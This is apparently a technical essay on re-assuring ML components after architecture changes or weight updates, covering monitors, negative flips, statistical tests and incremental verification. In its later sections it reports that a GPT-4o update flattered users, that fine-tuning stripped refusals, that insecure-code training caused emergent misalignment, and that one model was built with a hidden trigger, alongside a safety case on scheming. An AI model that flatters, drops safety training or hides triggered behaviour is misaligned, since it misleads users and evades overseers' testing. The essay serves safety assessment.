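A runtime monitor watches a system in use and triggers a warning or a fallback when something looks wrong. Engineers tune it to a particular model, sometimes without realising how closely. Picardi and colleagues suggest fitting a car with a moisture sensor to detect when fog is too thick for its sign classifier. The sensor's threshold comes from tests of how the old classifier's accuracy fell as the fog thickened, so retraining can make it wrong even though the sensor reads nothing inside the classifier. In an illustrative plot by Paterson and colleagues, a detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. If retraining on badly labelled photographs lowered that limit to 0.3, a sensor still set to 0.5 would let the car rely on the detector in fog too thick for it to meet the requirement.

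Improving a learned component can cause a monitor to raise a false alarm. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a farm drone whose camera records six bands of light, each of which may have its own learned component. When bands 1, 3 and 4 lead to a certain answer, band 2 agrees with a probability of 0.98, and a drop in agreement suggests that conditions have changed. Suppose the developers retrain only the component for band 2, which stops repeating a mistake that the others still make, and agreement falls to 0.93. The monitor then reports a change in the fields, although only the software has changed.

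Monitors that use the model's own confidence are especially vulnerable to changes in the model. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Many classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is about 0.73 when d is 1.

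Now suppose an update doubles every weight and bias in the final layer. The differences between class scores double, but the network still picks the same class for every input. The input that had a confidence of 0.73 now has one of 0.88. A monitor that hands control to a driver when confidence is below 0.8 would have done so with the old weights but no longer does. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this change. Longer training can have a similar effect, because the usual loss keeps falling as confidence rises on examples the network already gets right.

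Anyone who classifies changes by their effect on behaviour has to define "behaviour" to include confidence and any other value that another part of the system uses. If it means only the chosen class, the update counts as having no effect and the monitor fails unnoticed.

Some monitors read activations, the values computed by units inside the network. In the alarm network, the hidden unit computes h = max(0, 2x − 1) and the output is 3h. Suppose the training readings never went above x = 2, where h is 3, and a monitor flags any reading that gives a larger h as unfamiliar. An update changes the unit to h = max(0, x − 0.5) and the output to 6h. The output is the same as before for every x, but h now reaches 3 only at x = 3.5. The monitor therefore no longer flags readings between 2 and 3.5, although none appeared in training.

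Duplicating the hidden unit would have left this monitor working, because each copy still computes the old h. So a monitor can keep working after an architecture change but fail after a weight update that preserves every output. Most architecture changes, though, don't preserve the values a monitor reads. If the developers replace the hidden layer with a different kind, the monitor's input no longer exists, and the engineers have to design and validate a new monitor. After a weight update, they can often fix the old one by collecting new readings and resetting its threshold, which is less work but could be overlooked.

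### Tests of behaviour lapse either way

The usual objection to treating architecture changes and weight updates differently is that both void the behavioural evidence, which is often the most expensive part of the safety case. Engineers can measure a network's run time on a test bench, but showing that a car recognises stop signs in rare weather may take thousands of labelled photographs and many miles of driving, and a medical product may need a clinical study. If new weights already require repeating that work, the extra work for a new architecture may be comparatively small.

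*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) states that full revalidation is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because engineers can no longer get the training data. These obstacles apply to retrained models as much as to redesigned ones. The paper proposes setting limits on an update in advance and proving that any model within them meets a given specification, so that part of the work is done before the change.

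*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for the perception components of automated vehicles, gives the reply some technical support. It structures the argument around the perception task, so the claims stay the same whichever component does the task. When the component changes, engineers recompute or recheck the limits on how often it misperceives something. The test data sets don't depend on the component, and the limits for higher-level claims follow automatically. The procedure is the same for a new architecture as for new weights.

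However, the same procedure weakens the reply, because it makes behavioural evidence easier to renew. If the labelled test set already exists and a program can rerun everything overnight, the behavioural tests may take less work than designing a new monitor or establishing worst-case run time on a new processor. The reply is therefore strongest when new evidence has to be collected on roads or from patients. The effort needed to renew evidence also doesn't determine whether a change has voided it. For example, a network that answers correctly but too late is unsafe, even if the timing test would have taken only an hour.

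### What AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 require

AMLAS has separate claims for the type of model and for its parameters, which make the difference between architecture changes and weight updates visible, but it doesn't sort updates into these two categories. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to the original deployment and to every later deployment of an updated component. Engineers list their assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software libraries, check the real platform against the list, and test the component once it is installed. If the platform has a newer version of a library, they need evidence that it is compatible with the old one. The method is mainly for conventional learned components such as image classifiers, so a developer of large language models can't adopt it unchanged.

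Picardi and colleagues, some of whom also developed AMLAS, propose "transfer assurance" as an alternative to repeating all six stages after every change. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues would plan the retraining to limit the assurance work, and they suggest that new work on historic data and on the frozen parts of the model may be unnecessary. This seems right for the data but only partly right for the model. A frozen early layer produces the same activations for the same input, so a monitor that reads those activations can keep its settings. The final output can still change for any input, because every input also passes through the retrained layers. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model retrained this way.

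UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), better known as UL 4600 and now in its third edition, covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), an argument is valid under UL 4600 if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support that evidence. By this test, a claim about performance loses its support after a weight update just as it does after an architecture change. UL 4600 also covers infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety may depend, so an unchanged model could also need reassessment if the service around it changes.

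ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is more specific to learned components. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists the first edition, from December 2024, as the most recent. The document's clause on measures during operation includes continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and has a subclause headed "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". None of the headings in that clause is specifically about architecture changes. Ansys, which makes engineering software, describes the re-evaluation as a way to assess remaining uncertainties, find unexpected behaviour and notice early when operating conditions drift. A car maker would therefore have to revisit the argument even if the model stayed the same.

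According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to justify that the AI technologies they selected can fulfil the safety requirements, and to evaluate how differences between the development environment and the target computer could affect those requirements. Developers have to redo the justification if they replace the stop sign network with another kind, but usually not if they only retrain it. A new converter or processor would require them to compare the environments again, whether the network was replaced or retrained. Type approval rules determine whether an authority then has to approve the car again, as airworthiness rules do for an aircraft.

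### Renewing the safety case with each version

Recent proposals treat the safety case as something engineers maintain along with the software. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that an automated vehicle should never have an invalid safety argument after deployment. Engineers therefore have to finish the impact analysis before they release an update, and until then keep the old version running with any restrictions it needs. The paper uses field data as the main source of revisions to the argument, but new laws, standards and safety mechanisms can also prompt them.

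*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a template for systems that keep changing. It groups retraining, model updates, new data, new tools and changes to the surrounding software together because any of them can invalidate old evidence. The engineer argues that the new version is at least as safe as the previous one, and supports this with regression tests, incident trends and performance measures that have alert thresholds. All evidence needs a timestamp and a link to earlier versions. However, if engineers compare each version only with the previous one and allow it to be slightly worse, then after ten updates the system can be much worse than the version they first assessed in full.

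A safety case can also state in advance when it stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a Google DeepMind model was unable to scheme (roughly, to pursue hidden aims by deceiving people). It recommends that such a case name the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds within which it holds, and list model updates among the events that trigger reassessment. This prevents a developer from quietly applying an old conclusion to a new model, but the developer still has to decide how much of the evidence to replace.

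Zheng and colleagues suggest using the contracts between components to work out which evidence still holds. If an updated component still meets its contract, only that component may need new assurance. For the stop sign detector, the contract might set a detection rate, a deadline of 40 milliseconds and a limit on calibration error. A new version that met all three would not affect the claims about the planner and brakes, whether it had new weights or a new architecture. The update that doubled the final layer's weights would probably exceed the limit on calibration error even though it changed no decisions.

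Changing the boundary between components can invalidate several claims that depend on it. Suppose the developers replace the detector with a network that turns camera images directly into braking commands. The system no longer produces a list of detected signs for the planner to use or for a monitor to check against a map, and the requirement to find signs in 95% of frames no longer applies to any output. Adding a layer inside the old detector is also an architecture change, but those claims can all stay if the detector still meets its contract.

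## Testing whether the new version fails where the old one worked

When a change invalidates the old behavioural test results, engineers need new ones. If they still have the old version, they can run both versions on the same cases and examine every case where the answers differ. They learn much more from this comparison than from the new version's accuracy alone.

### Negative flips

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, of which the old version gets 600 wrong and the new one 500. Accuracy rises from 94% to 95%. The new version might have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected all 600 and introduced 500 others. Accuracy is the same either way. A case-by-case comparison might give this:

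| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,200 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 300 |

The 200 cases in the top right are negative flips, and they make up two fifths of the new version's errors. They can do more harm than errors the old version also made, because people have adapted to the old version. A nurse who has learned that a device is reliable on a certain kind of scan has little reason to double-check its results on those scans after an update.

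*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which is 2% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the 9,400 cases that the old version got right, which gives 2.1%. The difference is larger when the old version is less accurate. If it had got only 1,000 cases right, 200 negative flips would be 2% by the first definition and 20% by the second. A test report therefore has to give the denominator.

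The more accurate the new version, the fewer negative flips it can have, so rates are hard to compare between updates. Yan and colleagues therefore also compute a relative rate, which divides the actual number of flips by the number expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, the new version is wrong on 5% of all cases, so independent errors would produce 470 flips among the 9,400 cases the old version got right. The actual 200 flips are 43% of that.

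Neither measure counts cases that both versions get wrong in different ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues for counting them because users may have learned to cope with the old mistakes. Software can depend on old mistakes too. If the old version mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the car will still brake, but it may not if the new version mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow. An update can also make a model less resistant to attack without reducing its ordinary accuracy, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats such losses as a separate kind of negative flip.

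### McNemar's test and the rule of three

McNemar's test checks whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance, using only the cases that exactly one version gets right. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b cases newly wrong and c newly right, the statistic is (c − b)²/(b + c). In the example it is 100²/500, or 20. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and 20 or more about eight times in a million. The new version is almost certainly more accurate on cases like these.

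Comparing the versions case by case makes the test more sensitive. If the engineers had tested each version on a separate set of 10,000 cases and found the same totals, the corresponding statistic would have been about 9.6.

However, the test only shows whether one version makes more errors than the other. If 200 cases are newly wrong and 200 newly right, the statistic is zero, even though 400 results have changed. The test also gives every error the same weight. Someone still has to review the negative flips to see how serious they are and whether they fall mostly on one group of patients. Non-inferiority tests with subgroups address the second question directly.

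For the most dangerous situations, engineers may accept no failures in the test. Suppose the new version handles all n critical cases correctly. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 cases without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. These bounds hold only if the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use.

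The engineers also have to decide on n beforehand. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated testers trying to show that an update changed fewer than 2% of decisions when it actually changed exactly 2%. Testers who recalculated an ordinary upper bound after every five cases, and stopped as soon as it fell below 2%, wrongly passed 33% of these updates instead of the intended 5%. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checking, but they need more data. For an update that changes nothing, the methods Usama and Qadir propose need 172 or 451 cases to establish the 2% limit, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149.

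Running the old version twice and comparing the results is also useful. When Usama and Qadir changed only which inputs two language models processed together, between 0.7% and 1% of the decisions changed. Testers can't attribute a difference of that size to an update.

### Retrained copies against new architectures

If architecture changes were riskier for behaviour than weight updates, we would expect them to cause more negative flips. Yan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, twice on the same data. The two copies had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images were negative flips. Replacing the first copy with the larger ResNet-50 produced 4.89% negative flips, and replacing it with DenseNet-161, a network with a different pattern of connections, produced 4.03%.

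The new architectures had fewer flips partly because they were more accurate. The relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, was 30% for the retrained copy, 27% for ResNet-50 and 25% for DenseNet-161. After this adjustment, changing the architecture still looked no worse than retraining.

Comparing single networks mixes the effect of the architecture with chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so a repeat run produces a different network. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects by averaging the scores of several networks (an ensemble). The score that an ensemble of m networks with the same architecture gives an image is the typical score for that architecture plus a random deviation, whose variance is 1/m of a single network's. Two large ensembles of the same architecture, trained on the same data, should therefore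 give almost the same answers. Different architectures can have different typical scores, and averaging does not remove that difference.

An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose one image's margin averages 1 for the old architecture and −0.5 for the new one, with a standard deviation of 2 between training runs. With single networks, the chance of a negative flip is about 21% after retraining and 41% after changing the architecture. With ensembles of 16 networks, the standard deviation falls to 0.5, and the chance becomes about 2% after retraining and 82% after changing the architecture.

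The measured results fit this account. All the updates below start from ResNet-18, and the last column gives the relative rate:

| New version | Networks averaged in each version | Negative flips | Relative rate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | 1 | 6.44% | 30% | Yan and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 4.89% | 27% | Yan and colleagues |
| DenseNet-161 | 1 | 4.03% | 25% | Yan and colleagues |
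| ResNet-18, retrained | 16 | 1.70% | 9% | Yan and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 1.64% | 10% | Yan and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 1.95% | 12% | Zhao and colleagues |
| DenseNet-161 | 8 | 2.06% | 15% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Swin-Tiny | 8 | 2.60% | 19% | Zhao and colleagues |

When each version is an ensemble of eight networks, the relative rate rises as the new architecture becomes less like the old one, and it is highest for Swin-Tiny, a transformer rather than a convolutional network. This is probably the best experimental evidence that architecture itself affects which cases fail, but it isn't conclusive because Zhao and colleagues also used a different training schedule for Swin-Tiny. Yan and colleagues had thought that large enough ensembles might eliminate negative flips, even across architectures, but Zhao and colleagues found that the rate levelled off above zero.

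Products usually contain one network, not sixteen, so luck in training also affects their users. In the single-network rows, this luck is large enough to hide the effect of the architecture. A systematic difference still matters to an assessor because it would recur whenever the developer retrained the new architecture.

Negative flips also occur outside borderline cases. Zhao and colleagues found many among images that the old network had classified with a wide margin. Checking the inputs on which the old model was least certain worked well for Rane's rounded models, but it would miss these flips.

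Adding classes caused more negative flips than changing the architecture. When Yan and colleagues expanded a network from 500 classes to 1,000, 8.05% of all test images from the original classes became negative flips. This is also a borderline change, because the final layer needs more units but the rest of the network can stay the same. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes such flips to shrinking margins, which let a small shift in the boundary between classes change a previously confident answer.

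### Evidence from newer models

All those image networks are small and old by current standards. Echterhoff and colleagues extended the comparison to language models, fine-tuning both versions for a task before comparing them. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9% and produced 10.3% negative flips. The update from Phi 1.5 to the larger Phi 2 raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.0% and produced only 3.1%. The relative rates are about 52% and 20%, so the gain in accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap. The training data also changed in both updates, so the experiment can't show how much the change in structure contributed.

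Sheng and Lu compared more recent pairs, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. In their five main pairs, two of which also changed the width of the network's layers, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet every pair had negative flips. On a set of short programming tasks, the old models each solved 43 to 125, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those.

They also looked for a warning sign that would identify negative flips in use but found none that worked for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, using the new model's confidence to pick out the flip worked in 82–85% of random pairs containing one flip and one non-flip. A system in use doesn't know which questions the old model answered correctly, and without that information the figure fell to 59–63%. They then tried sending the riskiest 10%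 of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right.

The most informative design comes from medical imaging. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network on each of five kinds of image, including X-rays and breast ultrasounds. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the 50 copies did not all agree on 1.2% of blood cell images with one architecture and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another. Two copies will disagree less often than 50, so these figures aren't negative flip rates, but they show that retraining a network from different random starting weights can change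 a patient's diagnosis.

Lockfisch and colleagues also replaced EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B4, which has almost four times as many parameters. For breast ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points, so later retraining was less likely to change a diagnosis. For X-rays, accuracy barely changed (83.0% to 82.8%), but the level of agreement changed on 13.4% of images. The new copies disagreed on some images that every old copy had diagnosed correctly. A developer who compared only one old network with one new one would have found it hard to distinguish these effects from chance.

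### Copies that match on the standard test and differ elsewhere

Retrained copies can also differ in ways the usual test set doesn't reveal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. Which of these models it produces is arbitrary, and that model may behave differently from the others on unfamiliar inputs.

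Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The best copies on ordinary photographs weren't reliably the best on degraded ones. Copies of a larger model first trained on a huge image collection varied less, but their standard deviation still rose from 0.1 points on ordinary photographs to 0.8 on pixelated ones.

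D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in two medical systems. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease performed similarly well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain, although only 287 images came from the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than expected from sampling noise (p = 0.03). They describe the skin-type result as exploratory, and they had tested several skin types.

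This is why robustness results don't carry over to a retrained copy, even one with the same architecture, data and settings. Engineers could train several copies and keep the one that does best on the stress tests, but they would then need new stress tests for the final assessment, because choosing the best copy inflates its score on the tests used to choose it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that random starting weights often cause more disagreement than other sources of randomness, and suggests controlling them. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to reproduce but doesn't make the model safer.

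### Weight updates with effects outside their purpose

Fine-tuning often has a narrow purpose, such as improving answers to medical questions. Usama and Qadir measured how much such updates change a model's other answers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before and after LoRA fine-tuning, using multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. They counted every changed answer outside the declared purpose, including improvements.

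The medical update to Qwen changed 9.9% of answers to non-medical questions, and the one to Llama changed 15.9%. Fine-tuning for legal questions had similar effects. Average accuracy outside the declared subject changed by at most 1.3 points in any of these four updates. In the medical update to Qwen, about 4.4% of the answers to non-medical questions became right, 3.3% became wrong, and the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Average accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed the new errors.

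Another update was supposed to make the models file science and technology news under business. It did so for 83% of the articles, but also changed 21.8% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions and 30.5% of Llama's. This happened because "science" had always been option D and "business" option C in the training data, so the models had partly learned to prefer C to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the share of unrelated answers that changed fell to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama. Training the models on 400 altered facts changed 98% of Qwen's unrelated answers. Mixing in 400 unaltered facts reduced this to 12%.

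Fine-tuning can also erode safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. After fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, a Llama 2 chat model complied with about 16% of harmful requests, up from under 1%. A developer who had fine-tuned the model for an innocent purpose and tested it only for that purpose would have missed this change.

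In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as requests for advice. The original model gave none. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. So it seems to have depended on the meaning of the examples, not just the code in them.

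Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced similar behaviour by training models on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it in a larger one. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. A small amount of training can therefore repair a model's conduct, but it can also make it worse.

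Testing can miss some of these effects entirely. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave hostile answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger it looked normal, so comparing it with the old version on ordinary questions would have revealed little wrong. They built in the trigger on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such triggers arise by accident.

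### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans and angry or mistaken beliefs. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update and restored an earlier version. The company attributed the problem to changes in training and reported no change to the architecture.

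OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other adjustments. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to prefer the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to release the update because of the evaluation and trial results. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

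More test cases of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. To count negative flips, someone has to judge which answer is right, and a rater who enjoys flattery may mark a worse answer as better. The harm also built up over conversations, while many tests score one answer at a time. Reading a sample of changed answers, including those that scored better, might have revealed the problem sooner.

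### Training the new version to keep old successes

Developers can reduce negative flips during training by penalising the new version for departing from the old one. Ordinary distillation does this on every training example, so it also passes on the old version's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which gives more weight to examples the old version got right (six times more than the others in their best setting). For the retrained ResNet-18, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation cut negative flips only to 3.90%.

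Focal distillation also works across architectures because it compares outputs, not weights. When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, focal distillation reduced flips from 4.89% to 2.90% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%. A developer has to decide whether fewer new errors are worth more errors in total, and justify that decision in the safety case, since the extra errors may include some that a version trained without focal distillation would have corrected.

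Zhao and colleagues avoided that trade-off on ImageNet. They trained eight networks of the new architecture, averaged their scores, and distilled the result into one network, which made it less dependent on the luck of a single run. They did the same for the old ResNet-18. Negative flips between the two fell from 4.30% to 2.11%, and the new network's error rate fell from 24.66% to 23.10%. The distilled network runs no slower, but training takes several times as much compute. If the old version is already in use and wasn't trained this way, they add a penalty that pulls the new network towards it.

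For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues train an adapter on the new model. The adapter learns from the old version where its own current prediction is wrong, and from the new version elsewhere. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1%, and accuracy rose as well. The method reduced flips much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and it slightly increased them on HellaSwag in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. The two versions don't need identical layers, but the method compares them token by token, so Echterhoff and colleagues left out updates that changed the model's vocabulary. They also warn that biases in the old model could pass to the new one.

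Interpolation mixes the old and new weights. *RAGFlip* (2026), which deals with the search components of question-answering systems, credits Schumann and others with using it to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains of an update. In the alarm network from earlier, moving a quarter of the way from the old weight of 2 to the faulty 0.4 gives 1.6. The alarm then sounds above about 1.04, compared with 4.17 for the faulty weight and 0.83 for the old one, so the fault is smaller but still present.

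Interpolation needs an unchanged architecture, because each old weight must have a counterpart in the new version. But an unchanged architecture isn't always enough. Suppose the alarm network has a second hidden unit, max(0, −x), with an outgoing weight of 1. Swapping the order of the two units leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the weights of the swapped and original networks gives two identical units, max(0, 0.5x − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of 2. At x = 1, both networks output 3, but the averaged network outputs 0. Independently trained networks can differ in this way, so interpolation is safer when the new version started from the old version's weights. Penalties on the distance between old and new weights also need an unchanged architecture.

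Usama and Qadir compared several of these methods on the news-filing update. When they applied only a quarter of the change, 4.4–7.5% of unrelated answers changed across their medical and news-filing updates, but the intended effect on news articles fell from 83 points to between 36 and 45. Focal distillation on the training questions either left too many unrelated changes or, at a higher weight, removed nearly all of the intended one. They had more success with what they call anchoring, which keeps the new model close to the old one on unlabelled questions in the format used in deployment. Unrelated changes in Qwen fell from 21.8% to 1.6% and the update still had its intended effect, but Qwen lost part of its small gain in medical accuracy.

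Anchoring also compares outputs, so it should work with a new architecture that has the same answer options. However, Usama and Qadir tested it only on weight updates, and it worked much better for multiple-choice questions than for conversation. In open-ended chat, grouping the inputs differently altered the substance of 11–21% of replies even though the model was unchanged, and none of the updated models met the chosen limit on unrelated changes. Such tests can support certified limits on an update only when a program can reliably compare the outputs.

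### From test cases to physical systems

These experiments scored separate photographs, scans and questions, and none involved a machine that moves. A count of separate errors can be misleading for a system that acts over time. For example, the stop sign detector might face 20 signs, each visible in 100 frames. The old version misses five frames of every sign, and the car stops each time. The new version detects 19 signs in every frame but misses the twentieth completely, so the car runs that stop sign. Both versions detect the sign in 95% of frames, and McNemar's statistic is zero because 95 frames are newly wrong and 95 are newly right.

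Frames of the same sign also aren't independent, and these 2,000 frames show only 20 signs. If a detector made no errors in them, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 15% on the chance of missing a whole sign. Counting each frame separately would suggest a bound of 0.15%. Engineers need to count whichever unit the hazard concerns, such as approaches to a sign, patients or drives.

Recordings are also limited for testing software that controls a machine. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the car would be in a different place a second later, and the rest of the recording no longer shows what its camera would have seen. Comparing the versions beyond that point requires a simulator or a test track. Even then there may be no single correct action to score, so engineers compare outcomes such as collisions, stopping distances and how much time a person had to take over.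 They can still make a paired comparison if both versions face the same scenarios, but a low negative flip rate on photographs doesn't replace this comparison.

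## Reusing formal proofs and setting limits on updates in advance

Tests cover only the inputs that engineers try, but a formal proof can cover every input in a stated range. The alarm network from earlier computes h = max(0, 2x − 1) and y = 3h, and sounds the alarm when y exceeds 2. Engineers might want to prove that the alarm sounds for every reading x from 1 to 2. For those readings, 2x − 1 lies between 1 and 3, so h does too, and y lies between 3 and 9. Since y is always above 2, the alarm sounds for every reading in the range.

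*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of such a proof. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in it. For an image classifier, the region might be every picture made by slightly changing the pixels of one photograph, and the condition might be that the right class keeps the highest score. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves that the condition holds or finds an input that violates it. Incomplete verifiers can handle larger networks but sometimes stop without an answer.

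### How branch and bound reaches a proof

The alarm calculation was easy because the hidden unit stays above zero throughout the range. When a unit could be above or below zero, simple bounds can be too wide to prove anything. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives an example containing the expression max(0, 2x) − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that this difference is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 2. The property is true, but this bound can't prove it, because the bound combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, and no single x produces both.

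The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is below zero, both terms are zero, so their difference is zero. If x is zero or more, the difference is 2x − x = x, which lies between 0 and 1. These cases cover the whole range, so the property holds throughout it.

Branch and bound alternates between bounding the output and splitting any case that the bounds don't settle. Verifiers split either the range of an input or the state of a hidden unit, which gives one case where the unit's total is positive and one where it is negative. Splitting on every unit makes the bounds exact, but a network with 300 hidden units would then have 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers use a scoring rule to pick the splits likely to help most. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the bounds establish the property at every leaf, or case that isn't split further.

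### Reusing the tree after an update

When the weights change, the old bounds no longer apply, and a verifier ordinarily starts again from the unsplit problem. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that starts from the old tree instead. In their small example, verifying the original network took nine bounding calculations. Verifying the updated network took five when IVAN began at the leaves of the old tree, and three when it first removed a split that had helped little.

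IVAN reuses the tree of splits from the old proof, but computes new bounds with the new weights at each leaf and splits further where those bounds fail. Because it doesn't rely on the old proof's conclusion, an unsuitable tree slows verification but can't lead to a false proof.

IVAN can reuse a tree that splits on hidden units only if the updated network has the same architecture, because each split refers to a particular unit. Splits on inputs don't refer to hidden units, so a verifier could in principle start from them with a different architecture that takes the same inputs. However, Ugare and colleagues tested only updates that kept the architecture.

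Most of the tests used networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best case it was 43 times as fast, because the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28.

The speedup depends on the new weights being close to the old ones. On the image classifiers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting afresh after the weights were rounded to 16 bits, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after the coarser rounding to 8 bits. When Ugare and colleagues instead made random changes of 10% to every weight, IVAN was slower than starting afresh on four of the five image networks. Retraining from random starting weights would presumably leave even less to reuse.

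A verifier can also reuse intermediate results. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates for verifying several properties of one network. A template is a set of values at some layer for which the verifier has already proved that the output is safe. If all the values in a new problem fall inside the template at that layer, the rest of the proof is already done. In the alarm network, every h from 0.7 to 10 gives an output of at least 2.1, so that range could be a template. If the first weight drops from 2 to 1.9, readings from 1 to 2 give an h between 0.9 and 2.8. This range is inside the template, so the verifier can skip the last layer.

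Ugare and colleagues say their 2022 work on proof transfer adapted similar templates for use between networks. It covers only certain input changes, such as altered patches or geometric distortions of an image, and works with incomplete verifiers. A template needs matching units at the layer where the verifier compares values. The verifier also has to check the template again if later weights have changed. The template above would fail with an outgoing weight of 2.5 instead of 3, because 2.5 × 0.7 is only 1.75.

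Templates seem to save only a modest amount of time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a tool that chooses templates automatically. On digit classifiers, the tool was at most 2.10 times as fast as verification without templates. Where reuse worked, the tool was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

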